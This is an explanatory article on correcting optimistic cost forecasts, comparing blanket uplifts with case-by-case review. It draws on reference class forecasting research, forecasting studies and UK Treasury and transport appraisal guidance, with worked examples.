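# Blanket optimism-bias uplifts and case-by-case forecast correction: the record in infrastructure and defence, and what it implies for AI forecasts

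## What are a blanket uplift and a case-by-case correction?

A blanket uplift and a case-by-case correction are two ways of adjusting forecasts that tend to come out too low. Cost forecasts for large projects are the standard example. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2006), by the planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg, reports that after adjusting for inflation, the average rail project cost about 45 percent more than forecast, the average bridge or tunnel 34 percent more and the average road 20 percent more. Because the errors tend to be in the same direction, a forecaster can allow for them in advance.

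A blanket uplift adds a fixed percentage to every estimate in a class of projects. If past roads ran 20 percent over their estimates, every new road estimate goes up by 20 percent. A case-by-case correction adjusts one forecast using evidence about that project: a list of its risks, the view of outside experts, or a second estimate by people who do not run it. The uplift takes little effort but ignores the details of each project. A case-by-case correction can allow for a road that crosses a bog, but it depends on somebody's judgement, and judgement also produced the original low estimate. Forecasters of AI progress and AI risk face the same choice, with far fewer finished cases to learn from.

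### The planning fallacy and the two views

Forecasts are too optimistic partly for psychological reasons. Kahneman and Tversky (1977) described a "planning fallacy", in which people underestimate how long a project will take even when they have long experience of running late. Their report, *Intuitive Prediction*, was written for the US defence research agency and published as a paper in 1979. Wishful thinking explains some of the error, but they noted that it often persists when underestimating carries a penalty.

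Their explanation starts with how people plan. A building finishes on time only if no delivery is late, nobody strikes and the weather stays good. Each mishap is unlikely, but the chance of at least one may be large. With twenty independent mishaps at 5 percent each, it is 64 percent. People judge this combined chance badly by intuition, and adding a margin for slippage rarely corrects the error because the adjusted estimate stays too close to the original.

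Kahneman and Tversky proposed asking how long similar projects usually take instead of what might go wrong with the plan at hand. They called the first method the external approach and the second the internal approach. These are now better known as the outside view and the inside view. Kahneman and the management scholar Dan Lovallo used the term "inside view" in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993).

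Kahneman's favourite illustration, which Flyvbjerg retells, concerns a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. Its members privately guessed that they would need between 18 and 30 months. One of them, an expert in curriculum development, then recalled how similar teams had fared from the same point. About 40 percent had given up, and the rest had taken seven to ten years. He also thought the present team slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and finished in eight years. This is one anecdote based on one man's memory, but he gave an overoptimistic estimate even though he already knew how similar teams had fared. A record of only finished projects would also make the next team's prospects look better than they are, because it leaves out the teams that gave up.

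*Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo, 2009) describes an experiment in which psychology students gave "realistic" predictions of when they would finish their theses. Seventy percent took longer than they had predicted. The average time was 55 days, 22 more than forecast.

### The cost terms, on one £100 million road

Suppose a government plans a road and its engineers estimate that it will cost £100 million. This is the base estimate, the forecast before any allowance for risk or optimism. The finished road costs £125 million, which is called the outturn. The overrun is the outturn divided by the estimate, minus one, which here is 25 percent. An overrun is hard to interpret without knowing when the estimate was made, because estimates made early, before there is a design, have more room to be wrong.

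Before work starts, planners can use the record of finished roads to estimate how likely a new road is to exceed a given budget. In 2004, Flyvbjerg and the consultancy Cowi assembled data on 172 finished roads for the UK transport ministry. Half had overrun by no more than about 15 percent and four-fifths by no more than 32 percent. On that record, the new road has a 50 percent chance of costing no more than £115 million, its P50, and an 80 percent chance of costing no more than £132 million, its P80. The £125 million outturn would exceed a P50 budget but not a P80 one. Flyvbjerg recommends P50 for a funder with many projects, where savings on one can cover losses on another, and P80 or higher for a project with no further money available. Predicting a project's outcome from the distribution of outcomes in similar finished projects is called reference class forecasting, and most blanket uplifts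 come from it.

Contingency is money in the budget for risks that the planners have not removed. If the government funds the road at P80, £32 million of the £132 million is contingency.

The base estimate is usually lower than the P50, even when the estimators are honest. The Infrastructure and Projects Authority's *Cost Estimating Guidance* (2021), written for major UK projects, builds the base from the most likely cost of each component and warns that costs are more likely to be above that value than below it. In an example in the Australian Department of Finance's *Defining P50 and P80*, the estimate without contingency has only a 15 percent chance of covering the cost.

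### How far to trust the individual case

The 172 roads don't show how much weight to give the new road's own features. Kahneman and Tversky proposed a five-step method for deciding this, which they illustrated with a publisher forecasting a book's sales.

1. Choose a reference class. Books by the same author make a natural comparison, but there may be too few of them. All hardback novels give plenty of data and a very mixed bag. Books on the same topic may be the best compromise.
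2. Establish how that class has done, both its average and its spread. Say the average is 4,000 copies.
3. Ask the expert for an intuitive estimate of this book, from what she knows about it. She says 12,000.
4. Assess how well such estimates predict sales. The measure is the correlation between predictions and outcomes, written ρ, which is 0 for a useless predictor and 1 for a perfect one. Without past records, the analyst can ask how often she would correctly pick the better seller of two manuscripts. If the answer is 80 percent, a rough value for ρ is 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6.
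5. Start at the class average and move towards her estimate by that fraction of the distance.

Corrected forecast = class average + ρ × (intuitive estimate − class average)

For the book this gives 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000 = 8,800 copies.

The same calculation works for the road if the quantity is the percentage overrun, which Kahneman and Tversky thought easier to compare across unlike projects than cost in money. Suppose the class average is 20 percent, the project team expects 5 percent after studying its own risks, and past teams' expectations have correlated only weakly with results (ρ = 0.2). The corrected overrun is 20 + 0.2 × (5 − 20) = 17 percent, which makes the forecast £117 million. A ρ of zero would give every road the same 20 percent, which is a blanket uplift, while a ρ of one would leave the team's 5 percent unchanged. Much of the disagreement over the two methods is therefore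 about ρ, though the people involved seldom describe it that way.

Case evidence also narrows the range of likely outcomes less than most people expect. Under standard assumptions, the range for one case is √(1 − ρ²) times as wide as the range for its class, where ρ is the correlation between the case evidence and the outcome. A correlation of 0.4 therefore narrows the range by only 8 percent.

An expert may object that forecasts pulled towards the average will almost never pick out the exceptional case. Kahneman and Tversky accepted this, but replied that an imperfect forecaster can catch a few exceptions only by wrongly labelling many ordinary cases exceptional. A harder problem is that ρ is often a guess, and hindsight leads experts to set it too high. Kahneman and Tversky also said that nobody had yet systematically evaluated the procedure.

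Practitioners then simplified the method. Flyvbjerg's version has three steps (find the class, build the distribution, place the project in it) and no step for measuring ρ. Managers may use a lower uplift only if they have evidence that they estimate significantly better than their colleagues did on the earlier projects. The *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018) likewise states that an unbiased risk assessment should either match the class forecast or come with very clear evidence of why the project differs.

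### From one percentage to a full re-estimate

In practice, methods fall on a scale between the two extremes. The least specific apply a single percentage to a whole class of projects. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance* on optimism bias lists such percentages for generic project categories, for use where a department has no better data of its own. Optimism bias here means the measured tendency of estimates to be too favourable, whatever the cause.

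The next step is a narrower reference class, such as motorways instead of all civil engineering. *Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025), a review of 61 papers, describes a study by Servranckx, Vanhoucke and Aouam of 52 projects. In that study, matching on more project properties made forecasts more accurate but less reliable, because fewer past projects remained to learn from.

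Weighting by similarity keeps the broad class but counts the past projects that most resemble the new one more heavily. In the version that Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer proposed in 2012, the weights come from expert judgement, which brings back some of the inside view.

Project risk assessment uses the details of the project itself instead of a reference class. The team lists what could go wrong and gives each risk a probability and a cost. In the quantitative form, a computer then simulates the project thousands of times, randomly drawing which risks occur and how severe they are, and the analyst reads the P50 and P80 off the results. The output looks much like the distribution from the 172 roads, but every input is the team's own opinion. *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects* (2017) says such simulations are still an inside view and therefore prone to underestimation.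 The Infrastructure and Projects Authority advises against them for novel projects at very early stages, where they may give false certainty.

The most specific method is a full independent estimate, in which an office that does not run the project estimates its cost from scratch. Such an office has no motive to please the project's sponsors, but it can still fall for the planning fallacy if it adds up components and imagines mishaps without taking an outside view.

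Governments also combine these methods. One of HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026) starts with a £100 million project and adds an uplift of 66 percent, making £166 million. The planners then spend £10 million to eliminate a risk that would have cost £30 million. The base estimate rises to £110 million, the uplift falls by £30 million, and the remaining £36 million becomes the contingency. The forecast starts from the record of similar projects and is adjusted as planners learn more about this one, roughly as Kahneman and Tversky wanted. But this method probably leaves too little contingency, because the past projects behind an uplift presumably also removed some of their risks and still overran.

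### Why estimates come out low

The same low estimate can have four causes. The first is honest optimism, or the planning fallacy, in which forecasters believe their figure. The second is deliberate lowballing, or strategic misrepresentation, in which promoters put forward a low figure to win approval. For example, the government of New South Wales launched the Sydney Opera House before an election on a budget of A$7 million, and it eventually cost A$102 million. The third is plain error from poor data or models, which could as easily make an estimate too high. The fourth is a later change of scope, which raises the cost because the client buys something other than what the estimators priced.

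Researchers disagree about how much of the past gap between forecasts and outcomes each cause explains. A blanket uplift can be used without settling this, because it corrects for the whole gap at once, but it works only while the mix of causes stays the same. A case-by-case correction has to suit the cause. Better risk analysis, for example, doesn't help when a promoter already knows the true figure and reports a different one.

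### Five tests of "better"

The simplest test is average error, meaning whether forecasts still run low across many projects. A blanket uplift of the right size passes almost by construction. Suppose two roads each have a base estimate of £100 million and end up costing £100 million and £140 million. A 20 percent uplift forecasts £120 million for each, so the total of £240 million is exactly right, but each forecast is wrong by £20 million.

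The second test, spread, measures that leftover error. A single percentage uplift cannot reduce the spread, because the uplift changes every forecast in the class by the same proportion. Only information that distinguishes one road from another can reduce it, and using that information is the main benefit of case-by-case work.

The third, calibration, is how closely stated probabilities match how often events happen. About one project in five should exceed its P80. Unaided judgement is usually poorly calibrated. In the studies that Kahneman and Tversky reviewed, people gave ranges they were 98 percent sure of, but the true value typically fell outside them more than a quarter of the time. Weather forecasters were the exception, and Kahneman and Tversky credited repetition and prompt feedback, which few tunnel builders get.

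A fourth test is whether governments choose better projects. Applying one percentage to a whole class doesn't change how the projects within it rank, so it can affect how many get built, or whether money goes to roads or railways, but not which road looks best. It can also lead governments to reject good projects. Cantarelli and colleagues cite a study by Jenkins, Olasehinde-Williams and Baurzhan of 57 hydropower projects financed by the World Bank, in which reference class forecasting prevented some loss-making dams but greatly increased the number of worthwhile ones rejected.

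Finally, both methods can be manipulated. A promoter who knows that the ministry will add 20 percent can cut 17 percent from the base estimate and end up with the original figure. Under a case-by-case system, he can argue that his project is special, and he knows more about it than the reviewer does. Flyvbjerg warns that contractors may spend a reserve just because it is there, which would raise the final cost and make the uplift look accurate. In *The Green Book 2026*, its manual for judging spending proposals, HM Treasury tells officials that they should typically not allocate the contingency directly to the project.

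## When should one correction for a whole class beat a separate correction for each case?

Spread, drift, noise and shared bias determine whether a blanket uplift or a separate review of each project gives the better forecast.

### The error of each method

The comparison is simplest with the natural logarithm of outturn divided by base estimate. A road that costs its estimate scores 0, one that costs double scores 0.69 and one that costs half scores −0.69, so errors by the same factor count equally in both directions. A percentage uplift adds a constant to the logarithm of the estimate, which is 0.18 for an uplift of 20 percent. An error of 0.30 means that the outturn is about 35 percent above the forecast or 26 percent below it.

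Suppose a ministry corrects the estimate for a new road using the average log overrun of n finished roads in the same class. The standard deviation of log overruns within the class is the spread, t. If the ministry knew the true class average, its expected squared error would be t². Estimating that average from n roads adds t²/n, which raises the expected squared error by a tenth with ten roads and by less than 1 percent with 172.

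New roads may also differ systematically from old ones, perhaps because designs have become more complicated or because engineers have learned to estimate better. If the class average has moved by an amount d, the drift, every forecast is off by d. That adds d². When these errors are unrelated, their squares add up:

Blanket error² = t²(1 + 1/n) + d²

A reviewer who studies the new road forecasts its overrun from the design, the ground surveys and the contract. Her forecasts scatter around the truth, because she misreads some risks and nobody could foresee others. The standard deviation of that scatter is her noise, s. Her forecasts may also be too low on average by an amount b, the shared bias, because she relies on the team's documents and shares its optimism. So:

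Reviewer error² = s² + b²

The blanket correction is more accurate when the first sum is smaller than the second. Take a spread of 0.30, noise of 0.25 and a shared bias of 0.20, with a long record and no drift. The typical blanket error is √0.09 = 0.30, and the reviewer's is √(0.0625 + 0.04) = 0.32. The reviewer knows something about the road, since her noise is smaller than the spread, but her optimism adds slightly more error than her knowledge removes.

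| Situation | Blanket error | Reviewer error |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| Shared bias of 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Drift of 0.20, shared bias still 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Only five past projects, no drift, shared bias 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.32 |

Small changes to the starting case reverse the result. The reviewer does better if her bias is below about 0.17, if the drift is above about 0.11, or if the ministry has fewer than eight past projects.

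Those inputs are invented, but the 172 roads in Flyvbjerg and Cowi's data give a rough estimate of the real spread, t. The gap between their P50 and P80 uplifts, 15 and 32 percent, implies a t of about 0.16 if log overruns follow a bell curve. In a class that uniform, even an unbiased reviewer with noise of 0.25 would do worse than the blanket uplift. Reviewers are more useful where the projects in a class vary widely.

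### Combining the two

The ministry doesn't have to choose. It can first remove the reviewer's average bias: if her past forecasts came in 0.20 too low, it adds 0.20 to the new one. Then it starts from the class average and moves part of the way towards her corrected forecast:

Combined forecast = class average + w × (corrected review − class average), where w = t²/(t² + s²)

The weight w is large when the class varies a lot and the reviewer is precise. Here it is 0.09/0.1525, or 0.59. The combined forecast has a typical error of 0.19, compared with 0.30 for the blanket correction alone and 0.25 for the corrected reviewer alone. The combination is more accurate because the two methods make unrelated mistakes, which partly cancel.

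This is Kahneman and Tversky's rule in another form. Their weight, the correlation ρ, suits an expert whose estimates vary as much as the outcomes do. The reviewer's raw forecasts vary more than the outcomes because they also contain her noise, so the right weight is ρ². In the example ρ is 0.77, and Kahneman and Tversky's formula for the remaining range, √(1 − ρ²), gives 64 percent of 0.30, or 0.19 as before. Robert Bordley has worked out a Bayesian version for reference class forecasting.

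Unlike a uniform uplift, the combination can change the order of projects within a class. Suppose two roads would bring the same benefits, with base estimates of £100 million and £105 million. A 20 percent uplift makes them £120 million and £126 million, so the first still looks cheaper. Suppose the corrected review gives a log overrun of 0.35 for the first road, because it crosses a bog, and 0.10 for the second. The combined forecasts are then about £132 million and £120 million, so the second road is better value.

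This analysis rests on assumptions that a ministry can only partly check, including that the reviewer's errors are independent of the uplift's. If she has already leaned towards the class average, her errors will resemble the uplift's. With a correlation of 0.5 between them, the best possible combination has an error of 0.23 instead of 0.19.

The ministry also has to estimate the bias b, which it can do only from past reviews of projects that have since finished. Estimating it from k reviews adds about s²/k to the reviewer's squared error, just as a short list of past roads adds error to the uplift. Combining the two methods can still help without this estimate. If the ministry leaves the 0.20 bias in place and takes the midpoint between the uplift and the reviewer's raw forecast, the error is 0.22, lower than with either method alone.

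The hardest assumption to check is that the class is stable, because drift shows up only when new projects finish, and by then the ministry has approved many more. The formula also penalises overestimates and underestimates equally, and it estimates the typical cost. A few very large overruns pull the average cost in pounds above the typical one, by about 5 percent when the spread is 0.30. That gap matters to a funder adding up a whole programme.

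### Formulas against professionals

For decades, psychologists have compared mechanical prediction, in which a formula turns the facts of a case into a forecast, with clinical prediction, in which professionals weigh those facts using their own judgement. Grove and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction*, pooled 136 studies on health and behaviour. The formulas were about 10 percent more accurate on average. Professionals did substantially better in only 6 to 16 percent of the studies, depending on the analysis.

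This supports blanket uplifts less than it may seem to. The formulas used facts about each patient, such as test scores, and were more reliable because they combined those facts the same way every time. The equivalent for roads would be an equation that predicts the overrun from length, ground conditions and type of contract, not a single percentage. The studies show that professionals add a lot of noise when they combine evidence, but they provide little information about whether the evidence is worth collecting.

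Professionals sometimes predict about as well as a formula. *Comparison between clinician and machine learning prediction in a randomized controlled trial* reports how well therapists predicted which of about 130 patients would stop injuring themselves. The therapists were right 63 percent of the time and a machine-learning model 67 percent, a difference that could easily be chance. Adding the therapists' predictions to the model didn't improve it, though a trial this small could miss a modest gain. The researchers also found no link between therapists' confidence and their accuracy. If that holds elsewhere, a ministry would need to weight reviewers' judgments by their track records rather than by how sure they are.

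Bail decisions show noise more directly. American judges decide whether to release defendants before trial, and a statistical model can estimate the risk of releasing them. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, describes a 2018 study by Kleinberg and colleagues in which a model's release decisions, in simulation, could have cut crime by up to 24.7 percent or jailing by up to 41.9 percent. The same researchers trained a second model to imitate the judges, and it did better than the judges at reducing crime. Such a model keeps the habits that judges share but drops much of their inconsistency, so inconsistency was probably making the judges' decisions a good deal worse.

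The review also covers a 2025 study by Ben-Michael and colleagues that found the opposite. Judges deciding alone made fewer errors than the recommendations of a risk score, which was harsher than it needed to be. A fixed rule can also be bad, and the error formula does not automatically favour one.

Judges can also override an algorithm's recommendation after seeing it, which is closer to how a reviewer would use an uplift. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90 percent of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of these overrides were no better than random. The remaining 10 percent beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. So s varies greatly from person to person, and a single weight for all reviewers would be too high for most and too low for a few.

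### Which adjustments to a sales forecast help

The closest large body of evidence on shared bias comes from companies that forecast the sales of thousands of products. Software projects each product's sales from its history, and planners then adjust the result for things not reflected in that history, such as a coming promotion. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, collected more than 60,000 such forecasts and their outcomes from four companies. Adjustments improved accuracy on average in three of the four. Large adjustments helped most, small ones often reduced accuracy, and upward ones were much less likely to help than downward ones.

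Fildes and Goodwin (2007) explain in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* that large and small changes differ because a large change takes nerve. A planner who makes one will have to defend it to senior managers, so she usually has good information. Many small changes showed little more than that someone had looked at the forecast.

The researchers attributed the difference between upward and downward adjustments to optimism. At the three non-retail companies, in over a third of the cases where a planner raised the computer's forecast, sales came in below the original forecast. Adjustments at these companies cut the average percentage error by only 3.6 points. Banning upward adjustments and keeping the downward ones would have cut it by over 20 points. The researchers didn't recommend a ban, because promotions do raise sales.

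Optimism raises a sales forecast but lowers a road's cost forecast. A reviewer who decides that a road will overrun less than its class is therefore like a planner who raises a sales forecast, and her judgement deserves distrust. A reviewer who finds reasons to go above the uplift is arguing against the project's interest and deserves more weight. The analogy isn't perfect, since planners make thousands of forecasts and see the results within weeks, while road reviewers may wait a decade for one result. But that difference ought to make planners the better forecasters.

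At the fourth company, a retailer, planners' upward adjustments raised the average error from 32 to 65 percent. But the planners were often estimating how much stock would cover all but the most extreme demand, while still calling the number a forecast. Similarly, a project reviewer who reports a cautious P80 will seem to have a large bias if the ministry compares her figure with outturns as though it were a P50.

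*Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), an earlier version of the study, tested rules for correcting the planners' forecasts. It fitted each rule on most of the data and then applied it to later forecasts. The table gives average percentage errors for the planners' adjusted forecasts and for two of the rules.

| Forecasts | Computer alone | Planners | Midpoint of the two | Reweighted |
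|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, raised | 32.3 | 42.5 | 38.1 | 32.9 |
| Manufacturers, lowered | 52.6 | 29.8 | 49.3 | 28.6 |
| Retailer, raised | 30.3 | 47.7 | 38.5 | 27.4 |
| Retailer, lowered | 35.2 | 23.6 | 27.8 | 18.9 |

The midpoint improved the raised forecasts but worsened the lowered ones. Averaging works best when the two forecasts are independent, but these planners had seen the computer's figure before they changed it, so taking the midpoint halved every adjustment, including the good ones. The reweighted rule is closer to the combination formula because it uses past results to estimate how much weight to give the computer's figure and the planners' information, separately for raised and lowered forecasts. It had the lowest error in three of the four rows and was within a point of the best in the other.

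For the manufacturers' raised forecasts, however, reweighting only matched the accuracy of the computer's forecast alone. The planners' good news added almost nothing to accuracy there, at least by average error, while their bad news helped a great deal and they were already using it almost perfectly. A rule that banned the smallest half of adjustments didn't help, because large increases did the most harm and many of the small cuts were right.

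The researchers also warned that planners who learn about an automatic correction might distort their figures to get round it, or stop trying to forecast accurately. The ministry's measurement of their bias would then be out of date.

Later evidence is less favourable to planners. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025), in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, reanalysed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that adjustments typically improved forecasts for only just over half of products. Large downward adjustments again did best. They found little sign that planners were using relevant information the computer lacked, though supplying such information is the main reason to have a reviewer. Removing the bias from the adjusted forecasts improved them.

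### Overrides when the past is a poor guide

Judgement should become relatively more useful as drift grows or the record gets shorter. In *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele tested human overrides in a field experiment at a chain of spare-parts shops. For some products, an algorithm's sales forecast went straight into the stocking system, and for others the chain's merchants could change it first. Allowing these changes raised profits by 4.92 percent on average.

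The gain in accuracy came almost entirely from growing products, whose past sales are a poor guide to future ones. For these, the mean squared error was 5.98 with the algorithm alone and 2.35 when merchants could intervene. For established products, it was 2.26 and 2.25. Only 521 of the 17,476 products were growing, so the merchants' knowledge improved accuracy much for only about 3% of products.

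Kesavan and colleagues also worked out when overrides reduce error. Each override adds some random variation, so it must remove more error than it adds. For that to happen, the change the forecast needed must be, on average, more than half as large as the change the merchant made. Adding 100 units reduces error if 60 were needed but increases it if 40 were needed. On the published figures, the needed change in the experiment averaged about 87 percent of the change merchants made, well above that threshold. The overrides corrected hardly any average bias in the algorithm, so the benefit came from merchants' knowledge of particular products.

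Field data from another large retailer fit the same pattern. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, a summary by the researchers, reports that managers improved on the model when historical data were limited or conditions uncertain, and did worse when stakeholders put pressure on them or their incentives were misaligned. In the formula, a short record and drift favour the manager, and shared bias counts against her. A novel megaproject tends to combine few precedents, unfamiliar conditions and sponsors who badly want a low number.

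## How does the UK set and apply its compulsory uplifts?

The UK starts with a blanket uplift, which officials can reduce if evidence about the project supports it. Government departments and their agencies must follow the Green Book when they propose significant spending. HM Treasury requires them to raise their cost and time estimates to correct for optimism bias when they start comparing a proposal's costs and benefits. The size of the uplift depends on which record of past projects they use.

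### The Treasury table

In 2002, the engineering consultancy Mott MacDonald reviewed 50 large public projects for the Treasury, producing the oldest record still in use. The projects each cost more than £40 million and spanned 1982 to 2002, according to *TAG Unit A1.2 Scheme Costs* (2024), part of the Department for Transport's appraisal manual. The Treasury turned the results into a table of uplifts to accompany its 2003 Green Book.

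| Capital cost uplift, lower to upper bound | Standard projects | Non-standard projects |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings | 2% to 24% | 4% to 51% |
| Civil engineering | 3% to 44% | 6% to 66% |

Equipment and development projects, including IT, have a single range, from 10 to 200 percent. In the other two groups, a project is non-standard if it needs special design, for example because the site is cramped or the specification is unusual. Officials start from the upper bound, and a well-managed project should reach the lower bound by the time the government awards the contract.

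Officials can reduce the starting uplift by showing that they have dealt with the causes of past overruns, such as a weak business case or a difficult site. The Treasury gives each cause a share of the total bias, and officials score from 0 to 1 how far they have dealt with it. For example, if weak business cases account for 30 percent of the bias in a non-standard civil engineering project, and officials score 0.5 on that cause, the uplift falls from 66 percent by 0.3 × 0.5 × 66, or about 10 points, to 56 percent. The scores are a matter of judgement, so a team that underestimates its risks can also overestimate how well it has handled them.

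The table is based on only fifty projects of half a dozen types, an average of fewer than ten per type. The 200 percent figure for IT looks especially doubtful. *Peer Review Optimism Bias Research* (De Reyck, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2021), written for the transport ministry, compared it with an average of 69 percent in a far larger sample and suggested that it may no longer be accurate, "or perhaps never was". Officials without better evidence can still use the table, and the Treasury's 2026 worked examples take their uplift from it.

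### Reading an uplift off a curve

Flyvbjerg and Cowi's 2004 guidance for the transport ministry replaced the Treasury's pair of bounds with a curve of past overruns. *Optimism Bias and Contingency at Homes England* (Bartlett, Budzier and colleagues, 2024) explains how to build such a curve from 25 finished projects. The analyst ranks them from largest percentage overrun to smallest. If decision makers accept a 20 percent risk of overspending, the analyst raises the base estimate by the fifth-largest overrun, because five of the 25 projects, or 20 percent, overran by at least that much.

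Flyvbjerg and Cowi used 46 rail projects to derive an uplift of about 40 percent for a 50 percent risk of overspending and 57 percent for a 20 percent risk. A £100 million railway estimate therefore became £140 million or £157 million, depending on how much risk the funder would accept. The uplifts for bridges and tunnels, which the guidance calls fixed links, were 23 and 55 percent. Reducing the risk from 50 to 20 percent added 32 percentage points for fixed links but only 17 for rail, because a few of the 34 bridges and tunnels had overspent very heavily.

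The UK accounted for 128 of the 172 roads but only three of the 46 rail projects and four of the 34 fixed links.

### The larger record of 2020

The ministry later commissioned a much bigger dataset from the consultancy Oxford Global Projects, which had taken over Flyvbjerg's database. Its report, *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (2020), compares outturns with base estimates after removing general inflation. It also covers the three approval points of a UK project: the strategic outline case, when planners are still weighing options; the outline business case; and the full business case, shortly before construction.

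In the table below, each cell in the last two columns gives the full, outline and strategic figures in that order.

| Type | Projects | Median overrun, full case | Mean overrun by stage | P80 overrun by stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rail | 355 | 19% | 30 / 33 / 56% | 60 / 77 / 121% |
| Roads | 977 | 16% | 22 / 25 / 48% | 47 / 64 / 108% |
| Fixed links | 117 | 20% | 28 / 32 / 55% | 62 / 79 / 123% |
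| Buildings | 149 | 13% | 44 / 48 / 70% | 84 / 101 / 145% |
| IT | 5,303 | 0% | 42 / 50 / 69% | 50 / 60 / 111% |
| Land and property | 48 or 88 | −4% or 4% | −4 / 14 / 33% | 11 / 62 / 116% |
| Rolling stock | 20 | 30% | 35 / 38 / 61% | 64 / 81 / 125% |

The land and property row is the least reliable, since the consultancy's own tables disagree about the sample size and the median.

The typical rail overrun fell from 40 percent in the 2004 data to 19 percent here. Chance alone would rarely produce such a large gap, even with only 46 projects in the first sample, so the larger collection probably contains a different mix of rail projects. A blanket uplift can change a lot because the dataset has grown, even if new projects perform as before.

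The larger samples also suggest that projects within a class differ more than the 2004 figures implied. On the bell-curve assumption used earlier, the 2004 road uplifts implied a spread of about 0.16 in the logarithm of outturn over estimate. The 977 roads give about 0.28 and the 355 rail projects about 0.35. A reviewer with no bias and noise of 0.25 would do worse than the uplift if the spread were 0.16, but better if it were 0.28 or 0.35. The 202 British roads alone give only about 0.18, which is a good reason to base forecasts for British roads on British data.

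For six of the seven types, the median is the same at all three stages. Oxford Global Projects had not expected this and offered three explanations. The first is that construction risks remain until construction starts, however much planning a team does. The second is that planners anchor on early estimates and adjust them only slightly. The third is that most projects never have a major change of scope, so such changes affect only the upper end of the curve.

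In six of the seven types, the mean rises by 26 or 27 points from full to strategic case, and P80 rises by exactly 61. Separate samples of railways, office buildings and software would be unlikely to show such uniform increases. The consultancy probably estimated one stage effect, perhaps from data on major projects across government, and added it to each type's figures. If so, the 56 percent uplift for an early rail scheme combines the record of rail projects with a general allowance for being at an early stage, and the constant medians are a single finding repeated across six types.

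### What the reviewers questioned

De Reyck and colleagues judged the analysis rigorous on the whole and its recommendations plausible, but they couldn't repeat the calculations because the data were confidential. They also asked the analysts to test the curve on unseen projects by building it from some of the data and checking its predictions against the rest.

De Reyck and colleagues had several objections to the methods, including the emphasis on medians. Oxford Global Projects mainly compared medians when it tested whether two kinds of project belonged in the same class, and it suggested the median as the low end of the range for contingency. De Reyck and colleagues preferred the mean, because a funder with many projects needs enough money for the total. For ten £100 million rail projects at full business case, the median uplift of 19 percent would provide £190 million for overruns, but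 the mean of 30 percent implies that they will need about £300 million. For IT the median is zero, so a funder using it would set nothing aside for a class that overran by 42 percent on average.

The means may be too low, because the consultancy left out the top and bottom 5 percent of projects in each class, arguing that a few extreme cases would otherwise push uplifts very high. If 18 of 20 projects overran by 20 percent, one hit its budget and one overran by 400 percent, the full mean would be 38 percent and the trimmed mean 20 percent. De Reyck and colleagues objected that disasters are part of the risk a funder takes on, and that analysts should remove extreme cases only if they suspect errors in the data.

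The consultancy's later work for Homes England, the government's housing agency, gives average overruns of 62 percent for buildings and 73 percent for IT, compared with 44 and 42 percent in the transport report. Trimming may explain part of that gap, but the samples must also differ, because the later figure for roads is lower, at 16 percent compared with 22.

The reviewers also warned that small samples can hide real differences between classes. All six British fixed links in the data overran, by 60 percent on average, compared with 28 percent for fixed links worldwide. The consultancy recommended the worldwide figure because the difference was not statistically significant, but with only six projects even a large difference can fail a significance test. Six projects are also too few to form a separate class, so the ministry has no good option.

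For IT, the British sample of 171 projects is large enough to use, but the ministry took its 42 percent uplift from the international data. The British projects overran by only 9 percent on average.

De Reyck and colleagues also argued that uplifts would be smaller and more reliable if the government sent every project with a major change of scope back to the strategic stage for a new estimate, because the record would no longer include overruns that came from buying something different. Until that happens, they said, budgets should allow for scope changes, because clients keep making them.

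### Which estimate the uplift goes on

The reviewers' question about the starting estimate affected the published percentages most. A project team can add the uplift to the base estimate or to the average result of its own risk assessment (the risk-adjusted cost), which is usually higher. The ministry's 2006 manual, *The Estimation and Treatment of Scheme Costs*, applied uplifts to the risk-adjusted cost. Since July 2021 the ministry has applied them only to the base estimate. The table shows the old percentages, as De Reyck and colleagues report them, followed by the new ones.

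| Type | Strategic case | Outline case | Full case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | 44% → 46% | 15% → 23% | 3% → 20% |
| Rail | 66% → 56% | 18% → 33% | 4% → 30% |
| Fixed links | 66% → 55% | 23% → 32% | 6% → 28% |

Much of the sharp rise in the full-case figures comes from their different starting point. Under the old rule, a rail team with a base estimate of £100 million added its own allowance for risk and then 4 percent. Its total would match the new figure of £130 million only if that allowance was £25 million. A team with a £10 million allowance would have reported about £114 million.

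De Reyck and colleagues thought that either approach could work if analysts measured past overruns from the same starting point, and noted that a risk assessment usually predicts the outturn better than the base estimate does. But under the old rule, a team that overlooked risks got a lower final figure, whereas the new uplift doesn't depend on how many risks the team identified.

### The Green Book of 2026

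HM Treasury tells departments to base their uplifts on their own evidence first. They should measure how far past forecasts missed on average and look at similar proposals by other public bodies. They should then raise their cost and time estimates and lower their benefit estimates.

Officials can then reduce the uplift as they learn more about the project. They identify specific risks and may pay to prevent them if doing so costs less than bearing the risk. The uplift falls in proportion to the risk they prevent, and the remaining uplift becomes part of the contingency.

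The £100 million project in the Treasury's worked example is an imaginary scheme called Option Spruce. It counts as non-standard civil engineering, so its uplift starts at the upper bound of 66 percent. Officials then spend £10 million to prevent a £30 million risk.

| £ million | At the outset | After preventing the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Investment cost | 100 | 110 |
| Optimism bias adjustment | 66 | 36 |
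| Total | 166 | 146 |

The prevention cost joins the investment cost because the government will certainly pay it. The £36 million is contingency.

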